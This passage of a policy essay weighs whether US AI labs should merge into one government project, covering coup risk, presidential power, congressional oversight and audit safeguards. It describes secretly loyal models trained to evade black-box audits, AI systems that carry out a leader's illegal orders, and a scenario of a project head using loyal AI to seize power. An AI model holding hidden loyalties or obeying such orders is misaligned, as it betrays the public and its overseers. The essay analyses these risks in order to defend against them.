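In *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson describe three mechanisms. The most obvious is the loss of competitors. The remaining project would get the chips and staff that had been divided among several labs, and fewer outsiders would be able to catch it misbehaving. A rival lab has the expertise to notice that a model favours its maker, and a commercial reason to tell people. Customers who distrust one lab's model can also switch to another's, which gives every lab some reason to serve the public's interests.

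Merger would also concentrate power by reducing the public's access to advanced AI. Competing companies try to sell better models sooner and more cheaply, but a single project could keep its best systems for itself without losing customers to a rival. This would matter much more with future systems than with today's chatbots, because people without access to them might be unable to compete economically or politically with those who had it.

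The remaining mechanism is closer ties with the government. The president and senior officials have limited time, so a single project would get more of their attention than each of five labs would. It could also gain resources unrelated to AI, such as intelligence reports and legal powers. The government and the project would each become less able to act as a check on the other.

Letting other companies adapt and sell the project's models would preserve some public access. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that leaders could reverse this policy, whereas a company with competitors has to sell its models to survive.

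A merger with several labs triggers only some of these mechanisms. Suppose the government gained a veto over training at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and took a copy of each lab's models for its own use. All three would be more closely tied to the government, but they could still compete for customers and check one another's work. Officials could weaken that competition by delaying all three labs' public releases, sending scarce chips to a favourite, or using security clearances to stop researchers from revealing what they knew about a rival.

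Participants in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* thought a consortium was the most likely form of government-led project. Much of the competition between a consortium's members could survive if they trained separate models. If they pooled their chips for one training run, they would be a single project, even if each company kept its own name and shareholders.

### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

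Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers how a small group could take over a country. It focuses on future AI systems that are better than top human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning and hacking. A coup today needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom may refuse. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026) gives the example of South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024.

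A leader could replace such people with AI systems that obey only that leader. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which an army under pressure to deploy robots quickly trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. This could matter even if only part of an army were automated, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could stop other forces from intervening.

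A merger would reduce this danger from a lab's chief executive if officials could inspect the AI systems working inside the lab and veto instructions to obey the chief executive unconditionally. It would increase the danger from a president, because the lab could no longer refuse to supply an obedient model. The ability to refuse is already a weak protection, since separate companies might have little bargaining power if a president demanded models without safeguards, as Davidson said in the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025). Government contracts also often bar a company from recording how officials use its model, as Forethought notes, so the company may not learn of abuse.

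Secret loyalties pose a different danger, because a model would appear to serve everyone while it worked for one person. A chief executive could order AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which could then build it into their successors. Models with this loyalty might eventually control weapons. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that people can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that testers who can only put questions to the model fail to detect them.

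A merger could give government testers access to a model's weights and training data, making it harder for a chief executive to hide a loyalty in the model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors succeeded only when they had the weights and training data. Congress could give a regulator the same access without a merger.

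The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the US bodies able to test frontier models all belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to check whether a model is loyal to its developer's chief executive or a foreign government, but much less reason to check whether it is loyal to the president. Officials could also use their access to influence how a model behaves. According to IAPS's *AI Integrity*, more than 60% of federal employees use AI every day, so even a slight bias in a widely used model could affect many decisions.

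A president has less need for secrecy than a chief executive. Davidson told AXRP that a president could demand loyal systems openly, by claiming a legitimate right to command them. A company that trained a secret loyalty into its model would risk exposure if someone tested an old copy five years later with a better method. Military contractors might also notice something wrong while adapting the model to control particular weapons.

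If two labs supply the military, a secretly loyal model from one of them is less likely to be enough for someone to seize power. Davidson suggests that an OpenAI model could control a robot while an Anthropic model had the power to shut it down. Suppose each lab has a 5% chance of producing a secretly loyal model that nobody catches. If these chances are independent, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one model is secretly loyal, but only a 0.25% chance that both are. Both models would usually also have to be loyal to the same person for that person to seize power.

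That protection depends on the two labs being independent. If a merger let the same officials direct training at both labs, one order could corrupt both models. A single project would have no comparable second model, and the AI systems it used to check for secret loyalties might have them too.

The last danger is exclusive access, in which a few people keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, hack military systems or design weapons. Davidson said that lab leaders have this access by default, while a head of state would have to intervene substantially in AI development to get it. A merger would be such an intervention, and it would end the chief executive's exclusive access by bringing in officials. But it would give exclusive access to the president and a few aides if no one else could use the best models.

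The US government already has a limited version of this advantage through the voluntary review in the June 2026 executive order. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes this review as an "exclusive" preview. If AI progress became ten times as fast, a 30-day preview would cover as much progress as 300 days at the earlier rate.

| Danger | From a lab's chief executive | From a head of state |
|---|---|---|
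| AI staff loyal to one leader | Merger lowers it if officials inspect the lab's internal AI | Merger raises it, because the lab loses the right to refuse |
| Secret loyalties | Merger lowers it if testers get full access and several labs remain; a single project could raise it | Merger raises it if the testers answer to the president |
| Exclusive access | Merger lowers it, because officials share the access | Merger raises it, most of all in a single project |

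The table leaves out the person who runs the project for the government. In another scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, the US government combines all frontier AI development in Project Prometheus and appoints a scientist, Nathan Reeves, to lead it. Reeves gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Because he fears that the Pentagon will misuse superintelligence, he has these systems make every later system secretly loyal to him, including those used in military drones and tanks. When the president escalates a conflict with a foreign power, Reeves sends robots to surround the White House.

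Reeves, who is neither a private owner nor a head of state, gets his power from a government that gave him broad authority and then could not check his work. Putting the project under public control therefore does not by itself stop its leader from seizing power. The story depends on AI that can replace nearly all of a lab's researchers, and on officials who let this happen.

### How Mythos changed the assessment

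In April 2026, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners, a real example of exclusive access. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, a forum post from May 2026, argues that such a model reduces the number of people needed for a disruptive attack, because it finds and exploits software flaws with much less expert help. The post praises Anthropic for letting the owners of important infrastructure repair their systems first. But it also raises the concern that one company decided who could defend themselves, and suggests that people planning a coup might try to infiltrate or pressure whichever lab controlled access.

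This is a good reason to take the danger from hacking more seriously, but it makes only part of the path to a coup more plausible. Mythos could help with the attack, but the hacking scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups* also requires armed forces to have already deployed many fully autonomous weapons, which an attacker could turn against the government.

After Mythos, Davidson told Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that restrictions by either companies or governments could leave perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand people in control of an enormously powerful technology, and that most of society might not know what was happening. A merger would change who belonged to that group but would not necessarily make it much larger.

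The group's advantage might not last. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites an estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the best closed ones. It also warns that export controls and model reviews can be used to discipline companies as well as to protect the public. If other labs and open models catch up within months, a small group has little time to exploit its lead. But Davidson worries that AI could begin to improve itself, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into one. A six-month lead would then be worth about five years of progress at the old rate.

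### Security against theft

A single project would probably be harder to steal from than several labs. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to protect them and better access to the government's security experts. Suppose each of three labs has an independent 10% chance of losing its best model to spies in a given year. The chance that at least one lab loses its model is then about 27%. A single project would be safer overall as long as its chance of a theft stayed below 27%.

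Foreign spies would try harder to steal from a merged project, though, and might start earlier, before its defences were ready. It could also have more staff and buildings to protect than any one lab has now. Hadshar and Davidson expect the extra security to do more against terrorists and weaker states than against China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have even more reason to try.

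The government could also provide or require strong security at several labs without combining them. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why this would fail, though they admit they are not security experts. If they are right, the risk of theft is a much stronger argument for government help with security than for a single project.

Measures against theft can also help an insider abuse power. Letting fewer people examine a lab's models makes them harder to steal, but it also leaves fewer employees who could discover a secret loyalty in them. A chief executive or senior official could also cite security to justify keeping everyone else away from the best model.

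### Racing between labs and with China

Labs that compete to release the best model may cut back on safety work to save time. A single project would face no such pressure from other American labs, although its teams might still compete for chips and recognition. Regulation could reduce the pressure without merging the labs, for example by requiring them all to pass the same tests. Competition can also improve safety, because each lab has a reason to look for flaws in its rivals' models and to appear more responsible than they do.

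A single project would have a more uncertain effect on the race with China. It might increase the US lead by pooling American chips, and a larger lead would leave more time to pause for safety work. With a seven-month lead, for example, the United States could pause for three months and still be ahead.

Segal puts the US share of the world's AI computing capacity in May 2025 at about 75% and China's at about 15%. If four American labs shared the US total equally, each would have about 19%, slightly more than all of China, and merging them would create a project with five times China's capacity. But several companies also share China's capacity. If four Chinese labs shared it equally, each American lab would already have five times as much as its Chinese equivalent, and the ratio would stay the same if both countries merged all their labs.

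Hadshar and Davidson expect China to respond to a single American project by speeding up and trying harder to steal its models. That reaction is plausible, because a government that saw its main rival combine all its AI labs would have good reason to fear a military purpose. But China might not be able to keep up. Beijing could order its companies to pool their chips, but US export controls would still make it difficult to get many more. Hadshar and Davidson accept that they could be wrong if China is short of computing power.

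China could also try to slow the United States down. Hadshar and Davidson suggest it might blockade Taiwan to cut off the labs' supply of chips. Even if China did nothing, bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow a single project. If the labs spent six months reorganising, they would use up most of a seven-month lead.

Even a large lead would help safety only if American leaders were willing to use it to slow down. In a scenario from 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, the US government combines all the country's AI development in "Project Fortress" because it fears China will overtake the US. Officials who had justified a project this way would find it politically difficult to pause, even if they were further ahead than they had expected.

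### Elected officials or private owners

A merger puts an elected government above a lab's owners, which is a benefit if the alternative is a chief executive whom nobody can effectively restrain. Davidson told AXRP that existing checks on lab leaders were so weak that a single project could reduce the danger of a coup, if its designers planned carefully for one. He thought several regulated projects would reduce the danger further.

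Like a merger, regulation puts elected officials above private owners, because officials can pass laws that every lab must obey. A merger also lets the government use the models itself, which is the change that most increases the danger from a president. A merger is therefore a risky way to get democratic control that a good law could provide. Supporters of a merger would have to show that such a law was unlikely to pass or to work. That is a serious argument, because Congress has passed few rules for frontier AI.

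Davidson put the chance that someone would use AI to stage a coup in the United States at roughly 10%, a number he called "very made up". He wondered whether it should be higher, because the danger could come from either a lab or the president. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 5% from each. A merger that cut the risk from labs to 1% but raised the risk from the president to 10% would increase the total from about 10% to about 11%. With that cut in the risk from labs, the merger would lower the total only if it raised the risk from the president by less than about four percentage points.

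Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, lower than many other researchers do. Someone who thinks a race between labs would probably end in such a catastrophe could reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship, but only if a single project would slow the race.

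## Presidential control and the weakening of checks

The Pentagon, the Department of Energy or a new agency could run a merged AI project. The choice would affect daily work, such as hiring and secrecy, but it would matter much less in a serious dispute, because the president can give orders to all three and dismiss their leaders.

### Why command would tend towards the president

The president commands the armed forces, so military orders involving the project's models would go through the White House. The president also sets most of the rules on classified information, which gives him great influence over who may learn what the models can do.

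Declaring a national emergency gives the president further powers that Congress has written into law. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, counted more than 40 such emergencies still in force. He expects AI to produce more of them, because it lets foreign attackers find and exploit weaknesses faster than defenders can respond. He also fears that surveillance systems set up in a crisis would outlast it.

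In 1946 Congress tried to keep nuclear weapons at some distance from the president by putting them under the Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members he could remove only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Members of a similar commission for AI would now have much less protection. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that President Trump could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without such a reason, which ended a 91-year-old precedent, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" a president with officials "with whom he cannot work".

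The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, voting 5–4 to let one of the bank's governors keep her job while she challenged her dismissal. According to DLA Piper (2026), the majority placed the Federal Reserve among the bodies that do not exercise executive power. Congress could try to fit an AI commission into this exception, but it would be hard to argue that a commission exercises no executive power if it stops training runs and supplies models to the army.

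Trump has also dealt with the labs' leaders personally. Basu reported that he gathered them to sign the one-page September Accord and compared it to "a constitution". Unlike a constitution, which binds the president and which judges can interpret against him, the Accord left Trump free to decide whether the companies had kept their promises. When only a few labs matter, a president can settle a question with a few phone calls, and the agency responsible may find out later.

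### Appropriations and the Manhattan Project

Control of spending is Congress's strongest check on a president, but during the Second World War officials got about $2 billion for the atomic bomb while hardly anyone in Congress knew what the money was for.

Officials first funded the atomic bomb with money that Congress had approved for other purposes, such as the budget of the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 this was no longer enough, so they told a few congressional leaders about the bomb and asked them to hide the money and discourage debate. Congress approved $800 million under the heading "expediting production", and only seven or eight members knew what it was for, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson. She searched the records of the floor debates and found no one who had questioned the item.

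Few members of Congress asked questions about the Manhattan Project, which had cost $1.2 billion by February 1945. That month, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson reported in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that he had declined to answer several questions from a House subcommittee, which did not object to giving him more money. The War Department had also refused to let a Senate committee led by Harry Truman visit the plutonium plant in Washington state.

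Representative Albert Engel, who suspected waste, threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more about the project. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he himself did not know what the project was. He recommended giving Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". Engel eventually visited one of the sites. Truman had been vice president for almost three months but learned what the project was only after he became president in April 1945.

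This is a good reason to doubt that Congress would insist on answers about an AI project in wartime. But officials could not hide a merger of famous companies the way they hid a new project in the desert. They could more easily hide what the best model could do and how they were using it. Edmondson notes that some of the CIA's activities still do not appear in the public spending bills.

Private funding would weaken Congress in a different way. A project funded by investors and customers can continue unless Congress passes a law against it, and the president can veto that law. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 290 in the House if all 435 members vote. PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026) describes the party's largest majority since 1992, but a majority of 258 would still need 32 House Republicans to override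 a veto. If the project depended on federal money, the same majority could refuse to fund it without any Republican votes.

Congress would still have some financial power over a privately funded project. Federal law bars agencies from accepting most free services, and Congress can attach conditions to money the president needs for something else, such as soldiers' pay.

AI staff would make a project cheaper and easier to keep secret. The Manhattan Project employed 120,000 people and had trouble recruiting enough workers, so Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, worried that members of Congress were hearing rumours about it from their constituents. A project that used AI for most of its work would have far fewer employees who could start such rumours.

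### Congressional oversight after the 2026 elections

Congress can also hold hearings and subpoena documents or testimony. MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026) describes the outgoing Republican Congress as "a rubber stamp to much of Trump's agenda". Democrats won both chambers in November and will have subpoena power from 3 January 2027.

*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democrats have promised to investigate AI companies, Nvidia and the White House's ties to the industry. MPR News names Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Elon Musk as possible targets. A single election can therefore revive oversight, but the new committees will mostly investigate decisions that officials have already made. Lawfare describes one such Senate hearing, where members questioned the Pentagon's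 legal authority to buy company shares that it had already bought.

A secret AI project would be particularly hard to investigate. Rozenshtein describes the problem as a "double black box," a phrase from the law professor Ashley Deeks. The inner box is the AI model, whose decisions even its designers cannot fully explain, and the outer box is the classification system, which keeps most people from seeing the model at all. The outer box is probably the bigger obstacle, because a committee can judge the model's test results or read the orders officials gave it without understanding how the model works, but it needs access to those records.

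If a president takes advice from a chatbot instead of aides, Congress cannot call the adviser to testify about his decision, though the chatbot's logs may be more complete than an aide's memory. In October 2026, House Democrats demanded that Trump preserve his conversations with xAI's Grok chatbot (Cortellessa, 2026, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*).

Private ownership could help investigators because the company may hold its own copy of the records, and Congress can subpoena a company more easily than it can subpoena the White House. If a merger moved the model onto government computers, Congress could lose access to the company's copy.

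### Courts and the seizure of the steel mills

The best-known limit on a president's power over industry dates from the Korean War. In April 1952 steelworkers were about to strike, and Truman believed a steel shortage would endanger the country's defence. He ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the nation's steel mills. The companies sued, and within eight weeks the Supreme Court ended the seizure by a 6–3 vote in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952).

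In a separate opinion in the case, Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and explained that a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the same subject. Lawyers still use his three categories:

| What Congress has done | The president's power | A possible example with an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | At its greatest | A new law lets the president take over a lab and pay its owners |
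| Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain | The president takes temporary custody of a model after an accident that no law covers |
| Shown that it does not want the action | At its "lowest ebb" | The president seizes a lab during a contract dispute and ignores the procedures Congress has provided |

Truman's seizure fell into the last category because Congress had already passed three laws for such situations, and he had used none of them. One let the government take over a plant that refused a compulsory order, another let it acquire property through the courts, and the third dealt with strikes that threatened the whole economy.

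A president who seized a lab today without new legislation would probably be in the same position, because the Defense Production Act no longer authorizes takeovers. The government could argue that Congress never considered model weights, which would move the case into the uncertain category.

It could also try to reach the strongest category through a 1948 law, still in the US Code, that lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory military order. But the law covers "articles or materials", and a court would have to decide whether that includes a trained model.

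The Supreme Court has recently been sceptical of such stretched readings. Under its major questions doctrine, officials who claim very broad powers must show that Congress clearly granted them. Rozenshtein notes that the Court used this doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which he had cited in his lecture a few months earlier as an example of presidential emergency power. The ruling means that a president who seized a lab would be more likely to lose in court than the lecture alone suggests.

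Jackson also rejected the argument that Truman could take the mills because he was commander in chief. He would give presidents wide freedom to use force abroad, but the title did not put them in command of "the country, its industries and its inhabitants". This distinction is harder to apply to a frontier model, because the same weights can be used to attack a foreign network and to process Americans' tax returns. The government could therefore describe almost any demand on a lab as military.

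The steel companies whose mills Truman seized in 1952 had a clear reason to sue, and everyone knew who was responsible. A lab that agreed to merge would have no reason to sue, and judges rarely let ordinary citizens sue just because they think the government is breaking the law. Secrecy could also leave people unaware that the project had harmed them. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) adds that AI agents working online might not reveal that they belonged to the government, which would make it hard to know whom to sue.

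They also warn that AI systems could finish an unlawful action before a judge could stop it. Truman could return the mills, but a court could not easily undo a cyberattack or the copying of a model.

Courts would still be a useful check when a lab resisted openly, although Anthropic's mixed results against the Pentagon show that judges can disagree about how far to defer to the military. Jackson doubted that judges could protect a passive legislature, writing that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers".

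### Inspectors general

Most large federal agencies have an inspector general, who looks for waste and abuse and reports to the agency's head and Congress. These officials can see classified documents that outsiders cannot, so they would be especially useful inside a secret project. But the president can fire them. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires.

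The defense secretary can also stop the Pentagon's inspector general from investigating certain secret matters, though Congress has to be told. An inspector general would have less authority over work that a lab paid for itself, and would have fewer people to interview if AI systems did most of it. Logs of what those systems did could make up for some of this if officials kept them and let inspectors read them.

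The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, is better protected because the president cannot fire its head. Its auditors would still need the technical skill to check an AI project, and the executive branch would have to give them access.

### The press

During World War II, House Speaker Sam Rayburn saw one of the few members of Congress who knew about the atomic bomb talking to a reporter. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter kept quiet. Edmondson is not sure that a reporter with only one source would behave very differently in wartime today.

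Even so, the Manhattan Project led to more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to Aftergood (2014). Large organisations have trouble keeping secrets because so many people know some of them. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that Americans learned about the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. They expect officials to give their most controversial work to AI systems designed to protect government secrets.

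Journalists currently learn a lot about the labs because the labs are private companies. On the day of the Accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A researcher who gives a reporter information like this may be fired or sued, but could go to prison if a merger made the information classified.

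The labs must also disclose serious risks to investors before they sell shares to the public. A merged project that kept private shareholders would still have to make some of these disclosures, but one the government fully owned would not.

### Officials who refuse orders

Truman predicted in 1952 that his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, would give orders and nothing would happen. One person cannot supervise nearly three million federal employees, many of whom know how to delay an instruction they dislike. Rozenshtein argues that this difficulty has limited presidents more than the Constitution has.

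He thinks AI could remove the difficulty. Officials could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check every government memo against what the president would probably want. The model could even supply an opinion on matters the president had never considered, such as organic food labelling. The Department of Government Efficiency took a small step in this direction in early 2025, when it used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them a chance to resign.

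Rozenshtein's mechanism does not depend on superintelligence. Sorting emails is far from controlling the whole government, but a merged project would give the president's staff better models than the one that sorted those replies. O'Keefe and colleagues add that computers and model weights are easier to control centrally than millions of people with their own skills and opinions.

By default, AI systems lack two of the reasons employees have to refuse an illegal order. The law protects employees from punishment if they refuse, and a later president could prosecute them if they obey. But the current president can pardon them for federal crimes before leaving office. The board that hears federal employees' complaints about unfair dismissal is also one of the bodies whose independence NPR considers in doubt after the June ruling.

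At least at first, the project would still need people to write the instructions for its AI systems and maintain the systems. If a few of them refused, it could matter a great deal, but a president would also find it much easier to choose a few loyal people than to fill a whole department with them.

Bureaucratic resistance can harm democracy when civil servants obstruct a lawful policy that voters chose. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that better AI could make government both more efficient and more responsive. A president who could carry out an election promise within weeks would in one sense be more accountable for the result.

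### Whether a president is more accountable than a founder

The main defence of presidential control is that voters can remove a president but not a company's founder, the same democratic argument that favoured the Pentagon over Anthropic. Roberts reasoned similarly in June 2026, when he wrote that officials answer to the president "and the President to the people". Rozenshtein thinks this is a poor argument for giving the president complete control of the executive branch. Voters also elect Congress, which writes the laws the president is supposed to carry out.

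The defence is much stronger against leaving a founder in charge of extremely powerful AI. A founder who holds most of a company's votes may keep control for life, whereas a president has a fixed term, faces a separately elected Congress and needs its approval for most spending.

The November elections also showed that American voters can punish a president's party severely. MPR News attributed the result to high prices, the Iran war and concern about corruption. But voters had to use one vote to judge everything the administration had done, and they could not judge what it had kept secret. Trump also cannot run for president again, so the threat of losing an election restrains him less.

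Federalism also gives the states some power. They run elections and have their own courts and police, and a private data centre usually needs state or local permits. A project on federal property could avoid many of those permits, so the states would have more influence over a merger if the computers remained privately owned.

Elections protect least against a leader who removes checks gradually. Tom Davidson told the AXRP podcast that mature democracies have resisted military coups well but have been more vulnerable to leaders who weaken courts and legislatures over several years, as happened in Venezuela. Such a leader may still hold elections, but opponents become less and less likely to win. A president is easier to replace than a lab founder as long as elections remain fair, but he can do more damage while in office because he also commands the army and the prosecutors.

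## Rules that could keep a merged project accountable

A secret AI project could do a lot of harm in the two years between congressional elections, so its designers would need other limits on the people who ran it. Each limit would need an enforcer whom those people could not easily dismiss or mislead.

### Limiting what the project does

Hadshar and Davidson's limited project would do only pre-training and safety tests, and would have to share models close to its best with many private companies, which would sell access to them. A newspaper or opposition party could buy advanced AI from any of these companies, so the project's leaders could not easily keep it from their critics. The law could also restrict the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians, which would make it harder for the project to turn AI into political influence.

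The companies would have a commercial reason to enforce the sharing rule, and Congress could give them the right to sue if the project withheld models. But the companies would depend on the project for their main product and might be afraid to offend it. And if the project kept its best model secret, they could not tell how far behind their own was.

For a country that keeps several labs, Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring a central body's approval before any lab trains a significantly more capable model. This would slow a race without giving one project all the chips.

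### Buying critical AI from several suppliers

Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups recommends that governments guard against secret loyalties by using AI from several independent projects to develop military systems. The Pentagon could require this in its contracts, and Congress could refuse to fund weapons developed any other way.

Hiring several contractors would not be enough if they all used coding agents from the same lab. Three companies might each write drone software this way, and the agents could plant the same loyalty in all three products. Buyers would therefore need to know which models helped to build a system as well as who sold it. If all the country's labs had merged into one project, a rule requiring models from different labs would be impossible to follow without a foreign supplier.

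### Auditing models for secret loyalties

Questioning a model is a poor way to find a secret loyalty, but Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that checking the training data identified the planted examples. Forethought would give auditors access to the model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the training code with a full history of changes. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that defenders have one advantage because a secret loyalty has to serve someone in particular.

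The project could also make it harder to plant a loyalty in the model. Different teams could handle different stages of training, and several people could review all the code. When training ended, staff could calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights and store it in several safe places. If someone altered the weights later, they would no longer match the fingerprint, but a match would not rule out a loyalty planted during training.

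The audits also need an auditor who does not work for the president. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, propose that Congress set up its own technical team. It could do this by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science until 1995. The team would have a legal right to test the models that government offices use, and would report to Congress and, where possible, to the public. The auditors in the September Accord work for the companies they check.

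Until Congress acts, Dillingham and colleagues want independent researchers to audit the commercial models that many officials already use. If such audits became normal, people would notice when a lab or a president stopped them.

A congressional team could still fail for lack of money or skill. Congress closed the original Office of Technology Assessment by cutting off its funds. The staff of a single project would also know far more than outsiders about how to create and detect secret loyalties. IAPS judges that all the main defences, including audits of data and models, remain "significantly underdeveloped", so for now a clean audit would be only weak evidence that a model was safe.

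### Logs, Congress and the courts

A model with no hidden loyalty can still help someone abuse power. Forethought recommends logging who uses the most capable systems, for what purpose and with how much computing power. A single request to find a software flaw may look innocent, because people need to find a flaw whether they plan to repair it or exploit it. A reviewer with several months of logs could see whether anyone ever repaired the flaws.

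Forethought wants this information to reach several legislators from every major party, so that a president's allies could not keep it to themselves. Employees would need a safe way to report abuse, and the AI systems could alert outsiders if someone asked for help with a coup.

Reviewing logs mainly helps against a person who needs many harmful answers from a model. It would come too late if military AI obeyed a single illegal order. Leaders might also avoid keeping logs that a court could later demand, so the law would have to require the logs and let an outside body hold a copy.

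Judges could approve some uses of the AI in advance, and Forethought suggests they could also veto important military orders. Since 1978 a secret American court has ruled on requests for foreign intelligence surveillance, usually after hearing only from the government. It let the NSA collect Americans' phone records in bulk for years before an appeals court ruled in 2015 that Congress had never authorised this. A court overseeing AI would need lawyers with security clearances to argue against the government.

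### Who must approve a dangerous use

Forethought also gives specific advice for a centralized project:

- Governments should prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalization, and let several organisations sell access to the models.
- Legislative committees, courts and, ideally, allied countries should oversee the project.
- Formal rules should require the AI to follow the law, forbid its use for a person's or party's political gain, and guarantee that several bodies share the best capabilities.
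- No senior official should be able to make the most important decisions alone. Some could require several officials' approval, or even a vote of the legislature.

Suppose that at least three of five officials must approve a dangerous use of AI, such as a large cyberattack. If each has a 20% chance of wrongly agreeing, and they decide independently, the chance of wrongful approval is 5.8%. Exactly three can agree in ten ways, with a total probability of 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.12%. The chance that exactly four agree adds 0.64%, and the chance that all five do adds 0.03%.

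If a leader has chosen all five officials for their loyalty and each independently has a 90% chance of wrongly agreeing, the chance that at least three wrongly agree rises to 99.1%.

| The five officials | Approvals needed | Chance of wrongful approval |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | Three | 5.8% |
| Three independent, two loyal to the leader | Three | 41% |
| All loyal to the leader | Three | 99.1% |
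| All loyal to the leader | Five | 59% |

Appointing officials independently matters more than requiring more signatures. Even if all five loyal officials had to sign, wrongful approval would be about ten times as likely as with three signatures from a group of five independent officials. Independent officials can still all make the same mistake. If all five followed one legal adviser who had a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance of wrongful approval would be 20%, compared with 5.8% if they judged separately.

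American law makes this kind of independence hard to arrange. The Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress cannot itself appoint officials who exercise executive power. Forethought suggests that the legislature approve appointments and removals at the top of the project. The Senate can already reject nominees for many senior posts, but after the Court's June 2026 ruling, a law that stopped the president from firing the officials in those posts would probably be struck down.

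Some of the signatures would therefore have to come from outside the executive branch. A contract could let the lab veto especially dangerous projects, for example, though a lab that needed the government's money might not use its veto.

### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress once had a large say in decisions about a secret technology. In 1946 it created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, to oversee the new Atomic Energy Commission. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) describes the joint committee as one of the most powerful in the history of Congress.

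The law required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and in 1954 Congress extended this duty to the Pentagon's nuclear work. Every atomic energy bill went to the committee, which had about 20 staff when most committees could have only ten. Members insisted on seeing information while officials were still deciding what to do. From 1951, officials who wanted to share secret nuclear data with another country had to put the plan before the committee for 30 days, which gave it a chance to block the exchange.

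The committee's senators also held hearings on the president's nominees to the commission. They agreed to confirm John McCone as chairman only after he assured them that he shared their view of how to run the commission. McCone later worked with the committee even when this meant opposing the president's budget policies.

Senator Stuart Symington's experience shows how much the Joint Committee knew. He had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years when he joined the Joint Committee in 1971, and only then did he learn how many atomic weapons the military had and where they were.

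Symington was also shocked by how close the committee was to the agencies it oversaw. He was particularly disturbed by the influence of Admiral Hyman Rickover, who was promoting nuclear submarines and ships that cost billions of dollars. Another member, Craig Hosmer, had complained in 1960 that it was unclear which policies the committee decided and which the commission decided.

The committee was good at making officials act, but its members were committed to developing nuclear power and were poor at questioning whether it should expand. Members could serve for as long as they liked, and few left. The rest of Congress knew too little to challenge them. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished it the next year.

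An AI committee could become just as close to a merged project, especially if its members represented places with large data centres. Congress could limit how long members serve on the committee and give a second committee access to the same secrets. The second committee would increase the risk of leaks, but it would also challenge some mistakes that the first let pass.

Congress could not simply recreate the Joint Committee's powers. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto, which had let Congress or one of its chambers cancel an executive decision without passing a law. Congress could still require a project to wait 30 days before deploying a model, but stopping the deployment would take a law that the president could veto.

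A right to information is not enough either. The two intelligence committees have had the same right to be "fully and currently informed" since the 1970s, but in 2004 the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional". The Congressional Research Service attributes the Joint Committee's power partly to its members' personalities and the circumstances of the time, which a law cannot reproduce.

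### An international project modelled on Intelsat

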